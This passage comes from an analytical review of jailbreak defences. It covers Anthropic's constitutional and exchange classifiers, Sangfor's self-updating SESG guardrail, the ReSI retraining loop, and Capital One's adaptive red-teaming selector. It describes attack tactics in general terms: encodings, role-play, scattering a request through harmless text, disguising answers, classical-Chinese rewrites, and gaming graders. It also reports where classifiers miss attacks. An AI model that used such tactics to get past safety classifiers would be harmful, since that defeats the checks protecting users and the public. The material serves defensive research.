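The researchers also seeded a generator more directly, by giving a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and forbidden questions from the synthetic data, then asking it for new attacks. The model outlined a conversation in stages and then filled in each stage, so it could write multi-turn attacks, which WildTeaming's single-message logs lacked.

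Many of these attacks drew out something harmful without answering the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore compared each answer with the helpful-only model's answer to the plain question and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. They balanced the remaining attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

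Together, these attacks and harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. The prototype benefited from them. The improved system, which blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, didn't use them because the harmless questions came too close to the forbidden categories and added noise. Human techniques entered that system's data mainly through the transformations.

Sharma and colleagues also used a rule to address one family of attacks. They trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a coded conversation, whatever its content. The rule covers even codes that nobody has invented yet, whereas training on variants of one known code may not prepare a classifier for a different one. But it also blocks harmless requests, such as a child asking to exchange secret messages with a chatbot.

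### What the 95% figure covers

For the automated test, the researchers built classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the test attacks were attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers built them from published techniques, discoveries from their own red teaming of prototypes, and text transformations such as translation and encoding. They discarded any attack that failed against a helpful-only model, since it would have failed even without a defence.

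Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 prompts in which 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

Sharma and colleagues call all these attempts held-out, but they also use the term for a subset of 5,681 attempts built only from techniques and transformations absent from the training data. They needed this subset because they used one library of transformations for both training and testing, so parts of the full test resemble the training data. The 95% figure refers to the full test.

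The published figures still limit how badly the system could have done on the subset. Suppose that all 5,681 attempts belong to the 10,000, and that every one of the roughly 440 successful attacks was among them. The success rate on the subset would then be

$$\frac{440}{5681}\approx 7.7\%,$$

so the system must have blocked at least 92% of the attempts built with unfamiliar transformations.

That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the classifiers had learned to recognise unfamiliar tactics. The output classifier doesn't take the prompt as input, so a new tactic affects its verdict only by changing the answer. This classifier did better on the 5,681 attempts than on the full set. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar attacks more often damaged the quality of Claude's answers, which made them look more suspicious.

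An output classifier can therefore stop some new attacks without any examples of them. If the bookshop's chatbot names the murderer in plain words, the output classifier can block the answer whether the customer used librarians, museum guards or a tactic nobody has seen before. Only the input classifier needs to recognise the tactic, and larger input classifiers showed a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

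The researchers also used the jailbreak dataset to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which makes the result look better than it should. The effect should be small, because they set only two thresholds, using thousands of attempts.

The classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude conversations, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. They were less accurate on questions close to the forbidden subject, blocking an additional 3.4% of users' chemistry-related queries in WildChat and 26% of GPQA's graduate-level chemistry questions.

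Adding data from the harmless rules also improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40% at a fixed limit on false alarms. A classifier that can tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more students' questions.

### Adding more kinds of transformation

To measure how much variety helps, the researchers trained input classifiers on data with 1 to 66 kinds of transformation, and output classifiers on data with 0 to 11. They used a quarter of the full training data and compared how many attacks each classifier caught within the same limits on false alarms. Detection generally improved with more kinds of transformation. Larger classifiers and more training data also helped.

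The amount of data apparently stayed the same, so the gain came from its greater variety. This is consistent with WildJailbreak, where adding more examples built from the same tactics eventually stopped helping against human jailbreaks.

The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of human attackers, though. The transformations include translation and paraphrase, which a developer could think of without seeing a jailbreak. Isolating that contribution would require a control training set, like the unseeded data described earlier, that has the same number of transformations but uses only ordinary changes of language and wording.

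### The prototype against human attackers

Before building the improved system, Anthropic opened a prototype to human attackers. The prototype's rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company invited 405 people to take part through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and described the system's architecture to them. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions.

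Of those invited, 183 became active participants. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The total payout was $95,000, or about $20 an hour.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if its score for detail was at least half that of the helpful-only model's answers. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, the most successful participant got answers to only six questions across all of that participant's reports.

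However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for any company to deploy it. A classifier that blocks so many prompts can stop jailbreaks without recognizing them well, so the test is weak evidence that the classifiers had learned from the synthetic data to tell attacks from innocent prompts.

The best attacks mostly exploited the grading. Participants rephrased a question in vaguer and more innocent terms, or asked for very long answers likely to mention many of the points on the grader's list. The researchers judged many of these answers to be much less useful than their scores implied. No well-known universal jailbreak that states the harmful request openly succeeded. That could be because the classifiers had trained on known techniques, or because the output classifier recognised the answers.

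The researchers later replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries. About 14% succeeded against Claude with its ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Classifiers built with the improved method did better still, while refusing only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. But the participants had designed their attacks against the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the new version.

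In February 2025, Anthropic put a system guarding against questions about chemical weapons online for a week for people to attack. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

The most successful strategies included encodings, role-play and replacing revealing words with innocent ones. All were familiar tactics, and the training explicitly aimed to block coded conversations. The winners had apparently found versions or combinations that the synthetic data didn't prepare the classifiers for, since a training set can include a tactic but miss most of the ways a skilled person can use it.

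### Prompts and answers that look innocent apart

Anthropic continued to red team the design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two classes of attack that the design defended poorly against. A reconstruction attack scatters pieces of a request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. An output obfuscation attack has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt.

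Suppose a customer of the bookshop names each character in a novel after a flower and asks which flower committed the murder. The chatbot replies, "The tulip." A guard who reads only the chatbot's answers has no reason to object, because the same words could come from a conversation about a flower show.

More training examples can't solve this problem. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $h=1$ if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A classifier that reads only $y$ has to treat every exchange with the same answer alike. Its error rate on that answer therefore can't be lower than

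$$\min\{P(h=1\mid y),\;P(h=0\mid y)\}.$$

If one in every 100 answers about a tulip gives away a murderer, the most accurate policy for a guard who sees only the answers is to allow them all, which misses every spoiler. The staff could use proliferation to write a thousand versions of the coded conversation and train the guard on them, but the guard would then learn to block answers about tulips, including those for the 99 customers who had asked about flowers. A guard who also reads the prompt can use $P(h=1\mid x,y)$, which is close to 1 for the customer with the code and close to 0 for the gardener.

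This limit is strict only when the meaning of the answer depends on the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguises, including some standard encodings, can be understood without the prompt. An output classifier could learn to recognize those from examples.

More examples might also help the input classifier, which does read the flower code and the scattered pieces of a request. But it has to work out from the prompt alone how the model will interpret them, while the model can work through them step by step in writing.

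Both kinds of attack tend to make the model less capable, because it has to decode and disguise text while solving the problem. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capabilities less.

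### Reading the answer with its prompt

As the main remedy, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the old system's weakness to evaluating prompts and answers separately when the attacks depended on a hidden link between them.

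The change required no special training because the standard input classifier also worked well when it could see the model's answers. The researchers expected scattered requests to become easier to detect once the model began reassembling them, because the result often resembles the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block. The classifier's earlier training probably still mattered, since old examples could help it detect a new attack if it saw the part of the conversation where the resemblance appeared.

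Red-teamers attacked both designs and two later versions, which also read prompts and answers together. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
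|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the older design, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally vulnerable per query, a split of the 15 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that vulnerabilities are independent, although one red-teamer's discoveries may be related.

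The exchange classifier reads prompts and answers together, but it also differed from the older classifiers in other ways. It guarded Claude Opus 4, while the older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, though the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much. It also made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run and was a larger model than the old output classifier, so some of its advantage may have come from its size.

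The time needed to find the most successful attacks is also consistent with an improvement. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier achieved this, and it took 100 hours.

### Later versions and automated attackers

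The two-stage version needed less computation because a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. In the bounty programme, no single attack got the model to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A determined expert may therefore succeed even when a bounty turns up few jailbreaks.

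The production version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers Claude produces internally as it processes the conversation. These numbers are another source of information about the exchange, and the probe adds almost no computation because Claude has already produced them. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, an external classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores.

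Cunningham and colleagues trained an experimental probe on about a quarter of their synthetic exchanges and found that adding more didn't help. It did help to combine the probe with an external classifier, even though both had learned from the same kind of data. The probe's judgments differed more from the classifier's than two external classifiers' judgments differed from each other, so one could catch attacks that the other missed. Here too, the system improved because it had different information about each exchange.

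For this experiment, the researchers tested on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, excluding anyone whose exchanges had ever entered the classifiers' training data. Separating attacks by person is a stricter test than separating them by date, which Anthropic had done when it tested proliferation. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, but these were recorded attempts, so the red-teamers couldn't adapt to the probe.

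People then spent about 1,700 hours red teaming the full production version live, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues still recommend regular human testing, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit their defences to those tests. They leave the use of automated red teaming to improve the training data for future work.

Hours of human testing have since become a less reassuring measure of a classifier's robustness. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that an automated system from Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's safety classifiers within 48 hours. The system, Anvil, is built on Claude. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), it found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests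 and tied with them in the other. By comparison, human testers in one bounty on a biosecurity classifier spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions.

Developers could use Anvil's successful attacks to seed the next classifier's training data, and could collect them much faster than human attacks. But Claude devised these attacks, so the resulting data might miss approaches that people would think of and Claude wouldn't.

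## SESG: updating a deployed guardrail from thirty examples

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has people confirm each new kind of attack but automates nearly everything after that. Its system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), updates a small guardrail that screens traffic for business customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, a paper that Sangfor's engineers published with university researchers in August 2026, describes six updates to the guardrail after its release on March 30. Three dealt with jailbreak techniques and three with kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not been trained to block.

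SESG starts from at least 30 examples of an attack technique. A model turns them into rewriting rules, and generators apply the rules to requests that Sangfor already has. By contrast, proliferation has a generator imitate one jailbreak.

### From examples to rules

Sangfor's security staff hear about new attack techniques from customers, internal exercises, recent papers and security forums. They write a short report on how each technique works and what doesn't count as that technique, and attach the examples. This takes about two hours, and most updates need no other human work.

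A model then reads the report and examples and writes the rules. For a technique that rewrites requests in classical Chinese, it wrote four, covering register, indirect expression, framing and ornament. The generators apply them to plain requests from a store of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 benign ones. If $s$ is a stored request and each $o$ is a rule, the new example is

$$x=(o_{i_k}\circ\cdots\circ o_{i_1})(s),$$

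where the generator applies $o_{i_1}$ first and $o_{i_k}$ last. The new example keeps the label of the stored request.

This method separates the form of an attack from its content. Suppose the bookshop's staff collect thirty scenes of quarrelling librarians, all written to find out who the murderer is. A generator that imitated them would mostly write more scenes about murderers, and a guardrail trained on those might miss a quarrel written to find out a customer's address. With rules, the staff can turn every request in their files into a quarrel. Sangfor's files cover ten categories of harm that reflect local content regulations, including terrorism, profanity and damage to the country's reputation.

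The generators apply the same rules to harmless requests, which make up half of each batch. These requests serve the same purpose as WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts. Most are ordinary questions, but 20% to 30% closely resemble harmful ones.

Keeping the original label is safe only if the rewriting preserves the request. The developers found that too much framing could remove the harmful intent, so the generators keep the original label only in some cases. The system also discards a classical-Chinese example if a reader could reasonably take it for a historical or literary discussion. This prevents some labelling errors, but it probably also discards some of the best-disguised attacks.

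### Why three generators

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 share the writing, partly because any one of them would refuse some of it and partly for variety. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that a model with no memory of its earlier batches keeps returning to its most likely outputs. Those outputs differ between the three models, though all three follow the same few rules here. The developers didn't test whether three generators worked better than one. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a different approach to variety, in which 74 generators started from written definitions of each risk, without any seeds.

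Using three generators doesn't help if they all have the same weakness. SESG failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data because all three generators wrote the language poorly, and the staff had to take over. Thirty good human examples are of limited use if no generator can write more like them.

### Imitating new kinds of content

SESG handles new categories of harm differently. A request for help with gambling may be worded ordinarily, with no unusual form to turn into rules. The generators instead imitate the thirty examples directly, varying the topic and framing within the category.

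All the harmless examples in these batches are near misses on the same subject as the harmful ones. For gambling, a harmless example might be a question about how to discourage it or how banks detect illegal transfers.

Customers report most of these gaps. Software also looks for conversations whose embeddings lie far from the guardrail's training data, and flags groups of at least 30 similar ones for staff to review. A new kind of harm that appears in only a few conversations will therefore go unnoticed unless somebody reports it.

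### Checking and rebalancing a batch

Each batch contains about 4,000 examples, usually split evenly between Chinese and English. A model checks every label against criteria drawn from the staff's report. Asking it only whether an example is harmful would be less reliable, because a betting guide and a warning against betting share most of their vocabulary. For jailbreak techniques, the system also checks that the batch covers all ten categories of harm.

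None of these checks measures how closely the synthetic attacks resemble the human ones. *Fence* (2026) proposes such a check, in which a second model tries to tell synthetic examples from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the synthetic data probably contains patterns specific to the generator.

SESG then adjusts each batch to the deployed guardrail's mistakes. The guardrail classifies each example eight times, and an example counts as hard if the guardrail errs at least once or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples. For every 100 hard examples with a given label, it also keeps up to 50 easy ones if the guardrail handles that label relatively well, or up to 25 if the guardrail handles it badly.

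The published totals for role-play show the effect. The batch had 1,674 hard examples, and the system kept 2,235 in all, so 561 were easy. If $h$ of the hard examples were harmful and $b$ benign, then

$$h+b=1674,\qquad 0.5h+0.25b=561,$$

which gives $h=570$ and $b=1104$. The guardrail had trouble with nearly twice as many innocent role-plays as harmful ones. The final set contained about 1,380 benign examples and 855 harmful ones, so the rebalancing deliberately made the labels uneven.

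The developers compared this selection with several alternatives. The table shows the share of harmful test prompts each guardrail caught, then the share of benign prompts it wrongly blocked.

| Examples used for the new threat | Role-play | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 97.4% / 66.9% | 42.6% / 17.8% |
| All 4,000 | 97.6% / 1.4% | 96.9% / 2.0% |
| Hard only | 89.4% / 3.1% | 89.9% / 8.8% |
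| Hard and easy, with the two rates swapped | 95.3% / 1.4% | 96.6% / 8.0% |
| Hard and easy, as deployed | 97.7% / 1.7% | 98.9% / 1.5% |

The full batch did about as well as the rebalanced one, so the main benefit of rebalancing is a smaller training set. The saving grows with each update, because every update retrains the guardrail from its base model on all the data kept so far. The developers conclude that the direction of the rebalancing matters, but their evidence comes mostly from the gambling results. Swapping the rates raised false alarms there from about 6 to 32 out of 399, while for role-play it reduced detection only slightly.

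Keeping the hard examples may also counteract regression to the generator, since they should include the attacks least like those the guardrail already detects. But mislabelled examples also look hard, so the system keeps any that the earlier checks miss.

### Six rounds of updates

A typical update took 16 hours: two of human work, five of generation, three of checking and six of training. Two of the six updates needed an extra stage of reinforcement learning and took 24 hours. Sangfor's staff had previously spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat and handled at most four a month. In two months between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

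The developers report most results as $F_1$, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. If $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of benign prompts wrongly blocked, then

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}.$$

A perfect guardrail scores 1, or 100 on the scale used below.

| Round | New threat | Method | Before | After | After round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
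| 1 | Classical Chinese | Rules | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2 | False territorial claims | Imitation | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | Imitation | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Gambling | Imitation | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 | Role-play | Rules | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6 | Mathematical notation | Rules | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guardrail retained what it had learned in earlier rounds, and its scores on six general safety benchmarks either fell slightly or improved. The "after" scores are slightly inflated because SESG releases an update only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat, and the developers describe no separate test set for that decision. The classical-Chinese and role-play versions first scored 92.7 and 93.5, and reinforcement learning raised both above 95.

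Most of the improvement probably comes from the generated data. The developers gave the same batches to *AdaptiveGuard*'s system, which made a lighter update and scored between 86 and 94 on four of the threats. It never adapted to the false territorial claims or the dangerous advice, because its detector did not flag them as unusual.

Training the guardrail on one jailbreak technique did little to prepare it for the next. Its score on role-play rose only from 84.1 to 87.3 over the four rounds before it trained on role-play. Its score on mathematical notation rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over five rounds, two of which trained it on other jailbreak techniques. The reinforcement learning in round five raised its scores on all five threats it had already trained on, but lowered its score on mathematical notation from 73.2 to 68.7. This pattern comes from a single run, but it is what one would expect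 if the extra training fitted the guardrail more closely to those five threats.

### Where the test attacks came from

Sangfor took the test attacks from live traffic after setting aside the thirty or more examples for each threat, and its staff added some benign cases where the traffic had too few. Because the generators didn't write the test sets, the results are stronger evidence than a high score on WildJailbreak's own test.

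It is less clear how many of the attacks people wrote. One test set contains 1,039 harmful prompts in classical Chinese. It would be unusual for users of business chatbots to type so many, so automated tools may have produced some of them. The selection of prompts is also unclear, because the paper describes the harmful ones as prompts the guardrail let through, yet the original guardrail caught 97.4% of the harmful role-plays.

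The developers also tested the guardrail on attacks produced with three published methods, one for each jailbreak technique. These sets contain no benign prompts, so $F_1$ makes the results look better than they are. If the guardrail catches a share $r$ of the attacks, then

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

A score of 94.0 on the classical-Chinese attacks therefore means the final guardrail caught about 89% of them, compared with 60% for the original. The share caught rose from 70% to 94% for role-play and from 56% to 86% for mathematical notation.

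Both kinds of test use techniques the guardrail had trained on, so they are good evidence that it can recognise a known technique in new words and from another source. The low scores before each round are the only evidence about techniques it hadn't trained on.

### What the rules leave out

The classical-Chinese rules show how a summary can lose part of a technique. The staff's report lists four mechanisms, one of which depends on characters that have several meanings. None of the model's four rules covers this, though one specifies compact syntax. Another rule puts the request in a literary or academic frame, a stock jailbreak tactic that the report doesn't mention. The model may have taken this tactic from the thirty examples, which aren't public, or from its earlier training.

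Four rules also allow only $2^4-1=15$ combinations, ignoring order. The batch had about 2,000 harmful examples, an average of about 133 per combination. Any further variety had to come from the stored requests and the generators' wording. A detail that no rule mentions, such as the escalation in the librarians' quarrel, would carry over into the batch only by chance.

Research on other tasks suggests that models find it harder to infer a rule from examples than to apply one. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tested models on altered rules of arithmetic, most did better with a stated rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule. *InductionBench* (2025) found that models most often missed a rule altogether or made it too general. An overly general rule would be especially harmful here. For example, "write in an old-fashioned style" describes classical Chinese attacks but omits most of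 what distinguishes them.

Those models are now old, but *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found that models were still uneven at inferring rules in text games. However, in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, by Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), a model matched human performance by proposing and testing several candidate rules. SESG's model also has an easier task than these puzzles. The staff's report already explains how the technique works, so a good report may matter more than a few extra examples.

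Imitating the thirty examples would probably keep more of their detail than writing from rules. In *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), clinical notes written from real examples were closer to real notes than those written without any. But imitation might also copy the examples' subjects, which the rules are meant to prevent. SESG can already generate attacks either way, so the developers could have trained one guardrail on imitated classical-Chinese attacks and another on rule-based ones. They didn't report such a comparison.

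### ReSI: retraining on automated attacks

*ReSI*, published in October 2026, describes a research loop that retrains the language model itself. In each round, three automated attackers try to jailbreak the current model, starting from WildJailbreak's training prompts. An AI research agent then proposes ways to train on the successful attacks and tests them on a small scale. The best methods go on to full training, and the system accepts the safest result only if it scores within three percentage points of the original model on following instructions and answering harmless questions. The loop stops when no candidate qualifies.

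People contributed to these attacks only indirectly. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li et al., 2026) started its attacker with 16 methods distilled from papers, code and web pages. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) expanded 50 initial strategies to 200 by collecting more from public sources and having a program mutate and combine them. *MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) first trained its attacker on an existing dataset with 20 rewriting strategies. All three draw on already published human tactics, while Sangfor's staff can supply an attack that has just appeared in a customer's traffic.

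ReSI reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across four models from 86.0% to 31.5% on X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack that was not used in training. The reduction is large, but these attacks were generated by a program rather than by people. On another attack, H-CoT, the ASR fell from 72–100% to 0–18%, though the researchers had used some of the same test prompts to choose among the updates.

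The newly generated attacks weren't always necessary. For Safin-1, one of the four models, the accepted update used WildJailbreak's prompts and nothing from the three attackers. Its ASR on X-Teaming still fell from 64.8% to 43.4%. The other three models trained on new attacks and improved by 61 to 72 points, but they started from higher failure rates and went through more rounds.

Qi and colleagues tested unfamiliar tactics more directly. They trained a guardrail on their attacker's output but kept whole families of attack out of the training data. The ASR on those families was 54% when the attacker had 50 strategies and fell to 26% as the list grew to 200. When the list stayed at 50, further training reduced the ASR only to 49%. Training on a wide range of tactics seems to help with new ones. SESG had added only two jailbreak techniques to its guardrail before the mathematical one arrived,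 which may have been too few to produce the same effect.

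## Adaptive Instruction Composition: choosing tactic combinations by success

A pipeline with a long list of tactics can still produce repetitive data if it keeps returning to the few that work. WildTeaming avoids this by drawing its tactics at random, but most of its attacks then fail. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (April 2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the American bank Capital One replaced the random draw with a selector that learns from each success and failure.

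### How the selector works

The selector chooses from 50,500 plain harmful requests and 13,311 tactic descriptions, both taken from WildTeaming. The human contribution is again the tactics, because GPT-4 wrote WildJailbreak's plain requests, although Zymet and colleagues describe both as mined from the internet. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 672 million possibilities, far too many to try.

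In each trial, the program draws 500 request-tactic pairs at random, scores them with a small neural network, and puts the highest-scoring pair into WildTeaming's instructions. Mixtral writes the attack, the target model answers, and Llama Guard 2 judges the exchange. The network then adjusts its estimates. It receives each request and tactic as ten numbers derived from an embedding, so a success with one request also raises its estimate for similar requests. The program never reuses a pair that has succeeded, but it can try the same request with another tactic.

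A selector that always took the pair with the best estimate (exploitation) would soon settle on the first thing that worked. It also has to try pairs it knows little about (exploration). The program balances the two by drawing each pair's score at random from a bell curve:

$$\hat r_k\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\;\lambda v_k).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the estimated success of pair $k$, and $v_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, which is larger for pairs unlike those the program has already tried. The researchers set $\lambda$, which controls how much the uncertainty counts.

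Suppose the bookshop's staff estimate that librarian scenes work 50% of the time and guess 30% for foreign languages, which they have hardly tried. If the standard deviations are 0.05 for librarian scenes and 0.2 for foreign languages, foreign languages get the higher score in about one draw in six. Dividing $\lambda$ by 100 makes both standard deviations ten times smaller, and foreign languages then almost never get the higher score.

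Zymet and colleagues tested a cautious selector, which they call "subtle", with $\lambda=1$. They also tested an aggressive one, with $\lambda=0.1$ against Mistral-7B and 0.01 against two larger Llama models.

### More successes, fewer subjects

Each run had 10,000 trials. The similarity columns give the mean similarity between pairs of successful attacks and between pairs of the requests behind them, so higher numbers mean less variety.

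| Target and selection | ASR | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics | Attack similarity | Request similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, random | 25.2% | 2,408 | 2,293 | 0.271 | 0.168 |
| Mistral-7B, cautious | 36.3% | 3,021 | 2,904 | 0.270 | 0.152 |
| Mistral-7B, aggressive | 56.7% | 2,613 | 4,068 | 0.336 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3-70B, random | 8.8% | 864 | 876 | 0.262 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3-70B, cautious | 15.5% | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 | 0.152 |
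| Llama-3-70B, aggressive | 45.0% | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 | 0.240 |

The cautious selector succeeded more often than random choice with almost no loss of range. Against Llama-3-70B, it found 676 more successful attacks, and they covered 457 more requests. The aggressive selector found 3,624 more successful attacks than random choice but covered only 188 more requests, using each successful request about four times on average.

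On Mistral-7B, the aggressive selector's requests eventually became more alike than these averages show. Across successive batches of 500 successes, the similarity between its requests rose from 0.147 to 0.332, while the cautious selector's stayed close to 0.15. The similarity might have risen further in a longer run, though on Llama-3-70B it levelled off at about 0.26.

The aggressive selector's successes against Llama-3-70B still covered a wide range of harms but clustered around medical and health topics. Llama-3-70B may be weak on these topics, but Llama Guard 2 may also have labeled answers harmful too readily, because bad advice and harmful advice are hard to separate there. The selector gets a reward whenever the judge labels an answer harmful, so it can learn the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses.

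Zymet and colleagues also used each trained selector against the other model, without retraining it. The aggressive selector trained on Mistral-7B reached 25.4% on Llama-3-70B, nearly three times the rate for random choice. They take this as evidence that the models share weaknesses. However, both experiments used the same judge and generator, so the selector may have learned something about those instead.

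### How much the tactics mattered

The random runs allow a check on whether the choice of tactic made any difference. If every tactic on a list of $N$ were equally likely to succeed, $s$ successes should include about

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{s}\right)$$

distinct tactics. With 13,311 tactics and the 2,521 successes against Mistral-7B, that comes to 2,297, and the actual number was 2,293. The same calculation for requests gives 2,459, but the successes covered only 2,408. Successful requests therefore repeated nearly twice as often as chance would predict, while successful tactics repeated about as often as chance would predict.

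The results for Llama-3.3-70B, the third target, are similar. The Llama-3-70B results are unusable because the published number of distinct tactics equals the number of successes. Random draws would almost never produce this match, so it is probably a copying error.

So the request the program drew clearly affected success, but the tactic hardly did. Drawing three random tactics per attack instead of one also made little difference, producing 2,503 successes against Mistral-7B. Zymet and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the aggressive selector, which narrowed its requests much more than its tactics. They suggest that the targets' defences cover particular kinds of request but not necessarily particular tactics.

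Regression to the generator could produce the same result. If Mixtral turns most tactics into similar attacks, it won't matter which tactic the program draws. The study counts the tactics in the instructions, not in the finished attacks, and includes no run without tactics or with model-invented tactics.

The tactics were also less varied than their count suggests. The cautious selector's successful attacks on Llama-3-70B used 1,414 distinct tactic descriptions, but a cluster analysis grouped these into nine families. Four of them (fiction, role-play, obfuscation and false justification) made up about 89% of the total.

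In a test on HarmBench, the requests were fixed, so the aggressive selector could choose only the tactic. It succeeded on 100% of requests against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. These results don't show how much choosing tactics well helps, because the selector had up to 150 attempts at each request and the researchers report no result for random tactics under the same rules. Even at 8.8% per attempt, 150 independent attempts would almost always include a success. Some requests are much harder than others, so random choice would probably have missed a few, but it might not have done much worse.

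Using three tactics did help preserve the range of requests. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the aggressive selector found fewer successes with three tactics than with one (3,711 versus 5,579), but they covered more requests (2,725 versus 1,900). This is probably because the network had more inputs to learn from and so took longer to find the easy targets.

### Why selecting for success narrows attacks

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) examines when an attacker rewarded only for success begins to lose variety. From the first round, its successful attacks were more alike than the full set it had written for the same requests. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that most resembled an earlier failure. Keeping only the successful attacks already narrows the set, and training the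 attacker on them probably narrows it further.

Updating the target slows the attacks' loss of variety. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 50% of its original spread when the target stayed fixed, compared with 89% when the target also trained on the attacks, though Tava ran each version only once. Tava's earlier study also updated the target, and the attacks in two of its three runs first became more varied. All three runs fell below three-quarters of their original spread after 10 to 12 updates, so a developer who checked only the first few rounds would have missed the problem.

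Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker trained only for success succeeded 96% of the time, but the mean distance between its attacks was 0.02. Prompting a model without this training gave a mean distance of 0.24 and a success rate of 1%.

*Active Attacks*, by Yun and colleagues, describes trained attackers that ended up producing attacks in only one category of harm. The researchers retrained the target on the attacks found so far and restarted the attacker, which then found attacks in six of 11 categories. The broader data also gave better protection. Models trained on 1,024 of these prompts resisted 99.6% of attacks from the same method, compared with 45.0% for models trained on 1,024 prompts from a simple success-only attacker. This test favours the new method, which supplied the attacks, but it also shows that the narrow data gave little protection outside their own range. The models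 trained on those data resisted nearly all attacks from the success-only attacker.

Another approach is to reward variety directly. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. A diversity reward made successful attacks more varied in one configuration and improved results on goals absent from training. Training collapsed when they added the reward to the configuration that had worked best without it. Each result comes from a single run.

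### What a diversity score can't show

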